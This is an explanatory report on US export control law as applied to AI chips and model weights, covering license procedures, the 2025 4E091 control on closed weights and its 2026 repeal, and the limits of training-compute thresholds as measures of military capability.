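# Export Controls on AI Model Weights and Military End-Use Rules

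## How export control law works and where an AI model fits

Export control law governs which goods, software and knowledge may go to foreign countries and people, and for what uses. Most exports need no permission, but for some items, destinations and customers the exporter must first get a license, which is a government's permission for a particular transaction. Weapons are the obvious case. Dual-use items, such as gravity meters, fast chips and AI models, are harder cases because they have both civilian and military uses.

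An exporter has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will use it, and for what purpose. Any of these facts, alone or in combination, can trigger a license requirement. An item-based control requires a license because of what the exporter sends. An end-use or end-user control requires one because of the purpose or the customer, and can apply to an item that is not on any control list.

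### The two American regimes

The United States has two main export control systems. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) under the Arms Export Control Act. ITAR covers the defense articles and services on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR covers dual-use items and, in practice, many other items. A few other agencies run narrower regimes, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for reactor equipment and the Treasury for sanctions.

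Under BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 774—Commerce Control List Order of Review*, an exporter first checks the Munitions List in the arms regulations. If that list describes the item, even in a catch-all paragraph, the State Department controls it and the exporter need not check the Commerce Control List. Otherwise, the exporter looks for a matching entry on the Commerce Control List, starting with the entries for spacecraft and for military items that the State Department used to control. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the category (4 is computers), and the letter gives the type of item (A for equipment, D for software, E for technology). If the EAR cover an item but no entry describes it, the item is classified as EAR99.

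BIS's *Part 734* applies the EAR to every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world, except published information and items that another agency controls exclusively. The EAR also cover foreign-made products with more than a set share of controlled American content, usually 25 percent but 10 percent for some destinations, and certain foreign products of American technology. An item that is "subject to the EAR" does not necessarily need a license, but the exporter has to check.

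The 2018 Act provides the authority for these controls. Unlike earlier export control statutes, it has no expiration date, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. Congress stated in the U.S. Code chapter *Export Control Reform* (2019) that the government should use controls only as far as necessary to protect national security or further foreign policy. It also cautioned that controls are generally less effective when one country imposes them alone on items widely available elsewhere.

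The Act also provides for controls on "emerging and foundational technologies". The President must run an ongoing process across several departments to identify technologies that are essential to national security and that certain older controls do not already cover. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would limit its spread. They must also take public comments. Commerce then sets the controls, which, with some exceptions, must at least require a license for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo.

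The statute also lets Commerce impose interim controls on such technologies, such as by informing a person that an export needs a license. A notice like this to a single company is known as an is-informed letter. It lists the exports covered and binds the company that receives it, without Commerce having to issue a general rule.

### When an exporter needs a license

BIS's *Part 732* sets out 29 steps for the exporter, but the logic is simpler than that suggests. For an item on the Commerce list, the ECCN entry gives one or more reasons for control. Gravity meters, for example, are controlled under 6A007 for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. The exporter looks up those reasons on the Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons for control. An X in the cell means that the exporter needs a license, unless a license exception covers the transaction. The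 same gravity meter may therefore need a license for one country but not for another.

For Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, exporters consult separate embargo provisions instead of the chart, and these generally cover EAR99 items too. A longer list, Country Group D:5, contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Being on this list does not stop all trade, but many other rules apply only to the countries on it.

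The end-use and end-user rules in Part 744 of the EAR generally apply to every item subject to the regulations, listed or not. How they apply often depends on what the exporter knows. Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a company may normally rely on what its customer says unless there is a red flag, such as an order that makes no sense for the buyer's business or a customer who refuses the usual installation. The company must then inquire, and it may not protect itself by telling its sales staff to avoid the subject.

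Controls often combine these elements. One that took effect on November 19, 2026 covers advanced chips for AI, which US rules now call "super intelligence", or SI. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license to send the listed chips anywhere if it knows they will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip capacity. A shipment to a friendly country can therefore need a license because of who will rent the machines.

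If a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even if nothing crosses a border. This is called a deemed export. A conversation or a look at a screen can count as a release. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons for this purpose, so the rule may apply to one engineer but not to another with the same birthplace and job.

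### How agencies decide an application

An exporter who needs a license applies to BIS. Under BIS's *Part 750*, the bureau has nine days to check the application and then either decide it or refer it to other departments. Defense, State and Energy may review any application. Defense looks mainly at items that BIS controls for national security and regional stability, Energy at nuclear ones, and State at most of the range. (The regulation also gives a seat to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which closed in 1999.)

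The reviewing departments have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and a department that recommends denial must cite its legal basis. If a department sends no reasoned answer in time, BIS treats it as having no objection. When the departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee, whose chair decides. A department that disagrees with the chair's decision can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, not counting several kinds of delay, including some checks on the foreign recipient and requests for more information.

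If BIS intends to deny a license, it must say so in writing and, where security allows, explain why. The applicant has 20 days to respond and can appeal a final denial. A license covers only the items, end uses and parties in the application, and conditions may limit it further. A false statement in the application makes the license void from the day BIS issued it.

The chance of approval depends heavily on the review policy attached to the control. Under a "presumption of denial", reviewers expect to refuse the license unless the applicant gives them a reason not to. Under "case-by-case review", they start with no set answer and weigh the particular item, user and use. Either policy can lead to approval or denial, but a company facing a presumption of denial usually can't base a business plan on getting the license. Where several requirements apply to one export, BIS reviews the application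 under the policy for each. Commerce has no discretion over a few activities. Under the 2018 Act, it must deny a US person's application to support work on missiles or on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons if the support would make a material contribution.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) set many conditions. It capped total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. It also required the recipient to screen its own customers so that barred parties could not use the chips remotely. Before export, an independent laboratory had to confirm that each shipment matched the technical description in the license application.

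### Which part of an AI system is the item?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 defines an item as a commodity, software or technology. An AI system includes all three, and its parts can be exported separately.

Chips are easy to classify because they are physical goods with measurable performance. The Commerce list has entries for advanced chips (3A090) and for computers that contain them (4A090). Source code, the human-readable program that trains or runs a model, is software. The ordinary rules, including the one on deemed exports, apply to it unless its owner has published it.

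Training know-how fits the Act's definition of technology, which includes information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item", even if no one has written it down. An engineer who explains to a foreign colleague how to keep a large training run stable may be releasing technology, but this requires a license only if a control covers the subject.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever holds them can run and modify the model without the developer's help, so they may be the most useful part of a model for a foreign military to have. They are hard to classify because no person wrote them, as a programmer writes source code, and they don't describe how to make something. In January 2025, BIS put the weights of advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, under a new technology entry, 4E091. It removed that entry in November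 2026. Weights that no other entry describes now fall into EAR99 under the ordinary order of review.

With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers exchange only text with the model over the internet. For years BIS took the position that remote use of software, with no transfer of technology or source code, is not an export. The Commerce Department departed from that position in June 2026 in an is-informed letter to the AI company Anthropic. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called the letter novel both for treating a model as a controlled item in its own right and for treating access to it as an export.

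### One model, from classification to customer

Suppose a company in Oregon has trained a closed-weight model called Heron, which writes software, summarizes documents and interprets satellite photographs. The company wants to sell copies of the weights for customers to run on their own machines.

The company first classifies Heron, starting with the Munitions List. Heron is a general-purpose product not designed for a weapon or a military customer, so we assume that the list does not describe it. No entry on the Commerce list fits either, now that 4E091 is gone, so Heron's weights are EAR99.

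License requirements also depend on where the item is going. The Country Chart applies only to listed items, so it does not require a license to export an EAR99 item to a bank in Frankfurt or a freight company in Shanghai. The strict American controls on China are mostly in the entries for particular items, such as chips, and in the rules on users. The result would be different for a buyer in Tehran, because the embargo provisions also cover EAR99 items.

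Whether a sale needs a license can depend on who will use Heron and for what. The bank raises no concern, and neither does the freight company until it asks for help adapting Heron to sort intercepted radio traffic. Freight companies don't usually have intercepted radio traffic, so the request is a red flag, and the company in Oregon now has to find out who the real user is. If it is a Chinese military intelligence service, the sale needs a license, even though the same weights could have gone to a genuine freight company without one. The government might also learn of the risk before the Oregon company does and send it an is-informed letter.

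One engineer in the Oregon office is a Chinese citizen without permanent residence in the United States. When the company shows her Heron's unpublished training code, it makes a deemed export to China and has to run the same checks on the code and on her. If the company posted the weights and code online for anyone to download, they would generally fall outside the EAR.

Nobody had to run Heron in this exercise. The company would have classified it the same way whether it could find unknown flaws in a navy's communications software or failed at the task completely. Testing a model to learn what it can do, or help a user do, is called capability assessment. An exporter instead has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what, and does so mostly from lists, documents and knowledge of the customer. Under Part 732, license requirements depend "solely" on classification,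 end use, end user, destination and the conduct of US persons. Performance can affect classification if officials write it into a list entry, as they have for chips.

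## The 2025 US control on closed model weights and its repeal

BIS created 4E091, the control-list entry for closed model weights, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The entry was part of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which also restricted the sale of advanced chips worldwide. The law firm Steptoe, in *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, called the entry the first export control on model weights. BIS gave exporters until May 15, 2025, to comply, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule.

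BIS therefore never enforced 4E091. But the entry contains BIS's only general definition of a model too sensitive to export freely, and most of the difficulties with such a control are visible in its wording.

### What the entry covered

The single-line entry covers the "parameters" of an AI model trained using 10^26 or more "operations." The technical notes define both terms.

"Parameters" are any values a model learns during training, which in practice means its weights. The model's architecture and the code that runs it are not parameters. BIS reasoned that both are often public already, or that reverse engineering them is easier than training new weights.

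"Operations" are the mathematical operations in pre-training (the first, main round of training) and in any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not in collecting or curating the data. In an example from BIS, a single layer of a network connects every one of I inputs to every one of O outputs, so it has N = I × O parameters. Passing one data point forward through the layer takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations. Working backward to calculate how each parameter should change takes another 4N. Training on D data points therefore takes 6ND operations. By the same formula, a model with a trillion parameters, all of them active at every step, would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion data points, which for a language model are words or parts of words.

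Because later training counted toward the threshold of 10^26 operations, a model could become controlled after its developer had finished pre-training. For example, a model pre-trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 2 × 10^25 would have crossed the threshold during fine-tuning.

BIS also anticipated that a lab might stay under the threshold by having one model write training data for another. If more than ten percent of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training it too. Suppose a lab trains a new model with 7 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on unpublished text from an older model with unpublished weights that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. Neither training run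 reaches 10^26, but the new model's total is at least 1.2 × 10^26, so 4E091 would have covered it.

### Open models and the moving line

4E091 did not apply to published weights, whatever their size. This follows from the general rule that published information is outside the EAR, but BIS repeated it in a note and extended it to models that other people build on published ones. A company could take an open-weight model, train it further and keep the result private without bringing it under the entry, as long as the extra training stayed within an allowance. The allowance was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a reference figure, whichever was higher. (In the preamble, the explanation that comes before the legal text, BIS gave the first number as 2 × 10^25. The entry is what counts.)

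A second exclusion covered closed models that lagged behind the best open one. BIS would take the most advanced published model, as judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, and work out how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. This number was the reference figure. Any closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt from the control, even if its training took more than 10^26 operations.

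BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), the press release for the rule, described this as an exclusion for closed models "less powerful" than the most advanced open-weight model. The legal test instead compared the number of operations used to train the closed model with the number needed to match the best open one. If matching the open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt, even if its developer's secret methods made it better than the open model. An inefficiently trained closed model that used 4 × 10^26 would remain controlled even if it were worse. Benchmarks set the reference figure, but nobody had to run them on the model being exported.

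BIS also provided that the threshold should not fall when training methods improve, so it could only "float upwards", as the law firm ArentFox Schiff put it in *The Parting Blow*. In January 2025 the exclusion made no difference, because BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The exclusion would have begun to matter once someone published a model that took more than 10^26 operations to match.

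An exporter could decide for itself that a model was below the control threshold by relying on BIS guidance, or on technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute (the Commerce Department's testing body, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI). Otherwise it could ask BIS for a classification. The note adds "should such opinions have been published", so BIS evidently didn't want to promise that any would be.

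### Who could expect a license

The license requirement applied worldwide, including to Canada and the United Kingdom. It covered exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS gave "regional stability" as the main reason for control and added an anti-terrorism control for Iran, North Korea and Syria.

The deemed-export rule was looser than usual. Permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or in a listed group of close allies could work with controlled weights without a license, whatever their citizenship. The Chinese engineer in the Heron example could therefore have worked with Heron's weights.

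Law firms disagreed about the policy for reviewing applications. A post on LexBlog reported a presumption of denial for every application, while an article in the National Law Review reported a presumption of approval for the allied countries and of denial everywhere else. BIS had stated both policies in the preamble, the first on one page and the second on the next.

Under section 742.6(b)(14), reproduced in AGORA's archived copy, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS would presume denial for end users whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the listed countries. The section set no presumption for anyone else. LexBlog's reading is therefore wrong, because a German company faced no presumption of denial. It had no presumption of approval either, although BIS wrote one a few paragraphs earlier for chips going to the same countries. An allied applicant could have cited the preamble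 as a sign of what BIS intended, and would probably have got its license, but the binding text did not promise one.

The preamble and the regulation also used different tests. BIS referred to allied destinations in the preamble, but the regulation used the location of the end user's headquarters. Under the regulation, the Frankfurt office of an Indian company would have faced a presumption of denial even though it is in an allied destination.

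### The exception for companies based in allied countries

Most allied companies would not have had to apply for a license. BIS created a license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization for companies with their headquarters, or their parent's headquarters, in the United States or one of 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS said it had picked places whose governments take measures against diversion and whose firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served common interests. It left out some American partners, including Poland, Israel and Switzerland.

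A company that qualified could receive controlled weights anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Country Group D:5. Its facility had to meet security conditions that BIS had written for large data centers:

- The data center had to meet federal security standards consistent with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest general standard for cloud services, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. The core server area could have no windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.
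- The weights had to sit on dedicated devices that no other organization used. The operator had to limit how fast data could leave through every interface that led to them. If the full weights could get out through an interface within six months, that interface could offer only narrow functions, such as answering queries. For a one-terabyte file, six months works out at about 63 kilobytes per second.
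- The operator had to vet staff and run a program against insider threats. It had to refuse unescorted access to people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country or Macau.

These conditions probably applied everywhere outside the United States, including in allied countries, though this is less clear. The only paragraph of the exception that authorizes exports of weights includes them and does not exempt servers in countries such as Germany or Japan. Elsewhere, BIS stated that it wanted the most advanced American weights stored abroad "only under stringent security conditions". In parts of the preamble, however, it described the conditions as safeguards for riskier destinations. Companies had until January 15, 2026, to meet the conditions.

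BIS put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet. A customer in a country not on the list could still send questions to a model in an American data center, but could not have its own copy of the model.

### Models trained abroad

To cover foreign labs that train on American hardware, BIS used a foreign direct product rule, which brings a foreign-made item under the EAR because of the American technology used to make it. Such rules were written for factories, so this one used "plant" for the data center and "major components" for its chips and servers. If a lab outside the United States trained a closed model with more than 10^26 operations on listed advanced chips that were subject to the EAR, the weights were also subject to the EAR, wherever they were sent. They remained so even if the model was later fine-tuned or compressed on other equipment.

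This gave BIS jurisdiction but did not by itself create a license requirement. The foreign lab had the same exceptions and review policy as an American one.

Cloud computing left another gap. A foreign company can rent computing power in the United States, train a model there and have the provider deliver the weights to the company's American subsidiary. The weights are still in the country at that point, but the subsidiary can send them to its parent in minutes. BIS therefore added a red flag to its "Know Your Customer" guidance for cloud providers that help train a 4E091 model for a company based outside the countries on the allied list. The provider was expected to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, either apply for a license or tell the customer that it needed one. A provider that ignored the red flag risked liability for aiding and abetting a violation.

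### Three cases

If the Oregon company trained Heron with 2 × 10^26 operations, the weights are private, and no open-weight model comes close to Heron, then 4E091 covers Heron's weights.

Copying the weights to a Frankfurt data center run by the company's German subsidiary, to give European customers faster answers, would have been an export and needed a license by default. Because the subsidiary has an American parent, the exception would have applied if the data center met the security conditions. A German bank that wanted its own copy could have used the exception on the same terms, but the Frankfurt branch of an Indian bank would have needed a license, and BIS would have reviewed its application with a presumption of denial.

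Brazil was not on the allied list, but the company could still have used the exception for a server at its own subsidiary in São Paulo, as in Frankfurt, if the building was secure enough. The exception applied because the parent was American and Brazil was not in Country Group D:5. It did not cover a copy for a Brazilian bank, because the bank's headquarters were not in a country on the list. The bank would have had to use Heron over the internet, on somebody else's server. In Shanghai, the company would have needed a license even for its own subsidiary. Oddly, section 742.6(b)(14) set no presumption for that application, since the end user had an American parent.

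A hypothetical lab in Bengaluru trains a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations on American chips in India. The foreign direct product rule makes the weights subject to the EAR. The lab can run the model on its own machines without a license because it isn't sending the weights anywhere. To sell a copy to a company in Kenya, or to another Indian company, it needs a license from BIS and faces a presumption of denial. The exception allows it to sell to a French company whose facility qualifies. If the lab had bought its chips through BIS's program for approved data centers, another part of the rule would have required permission for the training run itself.

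The Indian lab could also have published the weights, which would have been much easier. 4E091 would then not have applied, and the company in Kenya could have downloaded them for free.

### The reasons BIS gave

BIS argued that weights are the part of a model an adversary most needs and finds hardest to make. Without them a model produces meaningless output, and training a new set takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. The chip controls were meant to keep adversaries from training their own weights, and 4E091 was meant to keep them from getting someone else's. Whoever holds the weights can also remove a developer's safeguards more easily. BIS justified its strict review policy by arguing that a single diversion might be impossible to contain because files are so easy to copy.

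BIS set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because weaker models were already stored all over the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would achieve nothing. It expected the next generation, trained at that scale, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. It also wanted to delay the spread of each generation's weights so that it had time to study the models and develop protections.

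The most specific military uses in the rule come from BIS's October 2022 chip controls. BIS found then that foreign militaries would use advanced AI to make planning, logistics and battlefield decisions faster and more accurate. They would also use it in autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. BIS also named calculations for designing and testing weapons, including weapons of mass destruction.

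BIS was much vaguer about the military uses of model weights in particular. It referred to "military end uses" without giving examples. Its concrete concerns were instructions for making chemical or biological weapons and AI agents capable of advanced cyberattacks, and its example of diversion was a terrorist organization obtaining the weights. The choice of example matters when judging the control as a military measure, because a terrorist group may gain a great deal from a model that explains what experts already know, but a major power's armed forces already employ such experts. BIS did not identify a military task that a model trained with 10^26 operations could do but a smaller one could not.

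### The repeal

The chip half of the rule was larger and had wider commercial effects. BIS required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but exempted companies based in the allied countries and kept its strict policy for D:5 countries and Macau. Every other country got a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 through 2027, and BIS would refuse applications once the quota was used up. Orders of up to 26.9 million units per customer per year did not count toward the quota. Approved data center operators had separate, larger allocations, which BIS set about a year behind what it expected the most advanced training runs to need. American companies with the broadest approval had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

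BIS had issued the rule as an interim final rule, which took effect before the public could comment. It received 67 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). On May 13, 2025, BIS announced the repeal in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements, and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS gave no separate reason for repealing the control on weights.

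The department promised to formalize the repeal by regulation and issue a replacement rule later, but it gave no timeline and did not indicate what the replacement would contain, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*. On the same day, the department issued guidance on Chinese chips, on diversion and on the use of chips to train AI models, including for military purposes, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

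A press release cannot remove a regulation, so the text formally stayed in force for another 18 months. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes trade regulations, last checked its copy for updates on August 26, 2026, and that copy still contained instructions the Diffusion Rule had added for chip license applications. Exporters faced a license requirement for certain weights that the agency had said it would ignore, but a later official could have withdrawn that assurance. When Commerce decided to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it sent the company an is-informed letter, although the regulations still contained an entry for closed weights.

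BIS formally repealed the control in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the same rule that restricts chips for data centers serving Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS filed the rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule's changes, including the worldwide license requirements, and said the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". It restored earlier chip controls for several groups of countries and added requirements for five more countries, including Brazil.

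The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), covers chips and servers but does not mention model weights. BIS was still concerned about what advanced models can do. It justified the November rule by the danger that adversaries would train and run models to develop weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, and to carry out cyber-espionage. It now tries to prevent this by controlling computing power and has no general control on finished models.

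### Was the weight control a good idea?

The criticism that the rule stifled innovation is stronger for the chip quotas than for 4E091. BIS observed that developers already held their most advanced weights closely, so the control would mostly have prohibited sales that developers were not making. Customers abroad could still use the models over the internet. BIS expected about 800 additional filings for the whole rule, including the chip controls. The main cost of 4E091 would have fallen on companies that wanted to run their models from data centers abroad, because they would have had to bring those sites up to the security standard. That would be a considerable expense for a company with hundreds of millions of users overseas, though it might want much of that security anyway.

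The diplomatic complaint does apply to weights. A Polish or Israeli company could not have bought a copy of a controlled model without overcoming a presumption of denial, while an American competitor could have installed one in Warsaw or Tel Aviv under the exception. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had defended the rule in the January BIS release as a way to "broadly share the benefits with partner countries". Internet access does share most of those benefits, but it doesn't give a government control over a system it may come to depend on. Governments that care about such control were right to see the list as a ranking.

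A more serious problem is theft, since thieves would ignore a license requirement. BIS tried to address this with the storage conditions, which would have made some thefts harder, but under 4E091 they applied only to copies that left the United States. A lab could have kept its weights on a badly protected server in Oregon without violating the entry. If the main danger is that a foreign intelligence service steals the weights, a security requirement for the original copy would do more than a license requirement for exports.

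4E091 exempted published weights, so a company needed permission to sell one copy of a closed model's weights to a Brazilian bank but not to publish them for anyone to download, including the Chinese military. BIS replied that open models were weaker than the best closed ones, that they helped researchers and small companies, and that these benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. It promised to keep monitoring the situation. This defense is reasonable as long as open models remain weaker. BIS had also planned for them to catch up, since the control threshold would have risen with the best open model and released the closed models below it. The control could therefore have protected only the lead of closed models over open ones, and could not have kept a particular capability from a foreign military once someone in any country had published a model that had it.

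One objection to BIS's use of training compute as the measure is that two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in what they can do. BIS called the number of operations a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available.

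## Training compute and other thresholds as measures of military capability

BIS wanted 4E091 to single out models that would help a foreign military, a terrorist group or a hacker. It chose to measure training compute, which any developer can calculate as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of data points (tokens, in a language model).

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, so 4E091 would not have covered its weights. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10^26 operations, so the entry would have covered them. Every numerical limit, including a speed limit, is arbitrary near the cutoff, and nobody would expect 13 percent more text to turn a harmless model into a dangerous one. It matters more whether models far above the threshold are usually more dangerous than models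 far below it.

N includes only active parameters. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through a small part of the network, so a very large model can fall well below a compute threshold. If a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion for each token, training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations, about a seventeenth of the threshold.

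### The case for counting operations

A developer chooses the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) before training starts, so it knows months in advance whether a compute-based control will apply and can plan its data centers and sales around that. A test of the finished model comes much later, and its result depends on the testers' skill. There is also no agreed score at which a model counts as useful to a navy.

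A regulator can also use the hardware to check how much compute a training run used. Suppose a lab uses 25,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40 percent of that speed. Together they perform 10^19 operations a second, so they reach 10^26 operations after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The cloud company that rents out the chips could do this calculation without seeing the model, and an inspector with the chip logs could do it during training.

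A high compute threshold also exempts universities and small companies, which cannot afford training runs above it. Requiring every developer to test for military uses would cost these groups a lot, and most of the tests would find nothing.

### How the line ages

The same number of training operations produces a better model every year, because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that matching AlexNet, an image classification network from 2012, took 44 times fewer operations by 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a faster pace for image classification, with compute requirements halving every nine months.

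For recent general-purpose models the pace seems to be faster still. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models that had taken different tests on a single scale of capability, and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that once took 10^26 operations takes 10^26 / 6^t after t years. The choice of estimate makes a large difference:

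| Estimate | Gain per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 1.7 times | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Halving every nine months | 2.5 times | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Sixfold a year (Ho and colleagues) | 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

BIS published 4E091 in January 2025 and formally repealed it 22 months later. At the sixfold annual rate, a developer could by then match a model trained at the original threshold with about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. The 25,000 chips in the earlier example would finish that training in a little over four days, compared with 116 days at the original threshold.

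BIS could not have solved this by writing a rate of decline into the entry, because the rate changes. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from the research group Epoch AI, dates one change to April 2024, when the best score on Epoch's index of capabilities began growing almost twice as fast as in the previous two years. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success.

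The clearest evidence that the 4E091 compute threshold had become outdated came from a developer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic later clarified that this count includes training after pre-training, according to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). 4E091 also counted that training, so the two figures are comparable.

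If BIS had kept and enforced 4E091, the control would therefore have missed most of the new models from Anthropic, one of the leading American labs, even though they were much more capable than anything available when BIS set the threshold. Anthropic could have sold copies of their weights to a company in Shanghai without a license, as long as none of the end-use rules applied. Anthropic keeps its weights private, however, so the gap would have had little practical effect.

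Replying to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be above 10^26. If so, the entry might have covered the company's strongest models, though not those just behind them. Nesov also guessed that one of the smaller models may have learned partly from Mythos. If more than a tenth of its training used text from Mythos, BIS's rule on model-generated data would have added Mythos's training compute to the smaller model's total and probably put it over the threshold.

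The disclosure also weakens the argument that compute is easy to check. Nesov, who follows these numbers closely, had guessed that a group of Claude models took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, but they now appear to have taken fewer than 10^26. Labs usually keep these figures secret from competitors. A regulator can verify a training run with records from the developer or cloud company, but under 4E091 exporters classified their own models and BIS had no routine access to such records.

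Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute can miss capable models when used alone, and that it had already left an incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face outside regulation, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California law on large AI developers, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 instead. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

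That proposal concerns safety rules inside the United States, but an export control could use the same threshold. It would soon be outdated, because at the sixfold rate a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress. A lower threshold also covers older models. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023 would exceed it, even though a developer could match that model two years later with about 6 × 10^23. BIS could have avoided this by exempting models trained before a certain date, but in 4E091 it let the threshold move only upwards.

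Another candidate is pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan discussed it as a way for labs to agree on when to slow down, following a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. For export control, it would have one clear advantage over compute, because two models with the same loss would be treated the same even if one took more compute to train. But pre-training loss does not measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, including much of the skill at writing code and solving scientific problems that a foreign military would want.

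### Useful to a military, or just capable?

The software a drone uses to recognize a tank has to run on a small chip, many times a second, without relying on a radio link that the enemy could jam. A huge general-purpose model would be worse at this than a small specialized one, and probably wouldn't fit on the chip.

Suppose an arms company builds a recognition model with 100 million parameters, which cuts each picture into 1,000 patches and processes them like tokens. The company trains it on 10 million pictures, passing through the whole set 100 times, for a total of 10^12 patches. By the same formula, training takes 6 × 10^8 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^20 operations, about 1/170,000 of the threshold in 4E091. One of the 25,000 chips from the earlier example could do it in 17 days. A compute threshold low enough to cover this model would also cover civilian software such as programs that sort personal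 photos.

The value of a specialized military model depends mostly on its data, such as aerial pictures of camouflaged tanks in bad weather, and on how well it works with the rest of the weapon. The number of operations used to train it measures neither. Specialized models may also handle radar and jamming signals well, and BIS named both radar and jamming among its concerns in 2022.

For other military work, general capability matters a great deal. A model that is better at programming will usually be better at finding flaws in a navy's communications software, and one that reads and reasons well will be more useful to an intelligence analyst or a logistics staff. For this work, a compute threshold gives some indication of danger, at least among models trained at about the same time. But an armed force that obtains a model just below the threshold can fine-tune it on its own documents for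 a small fraction of the original training cost.

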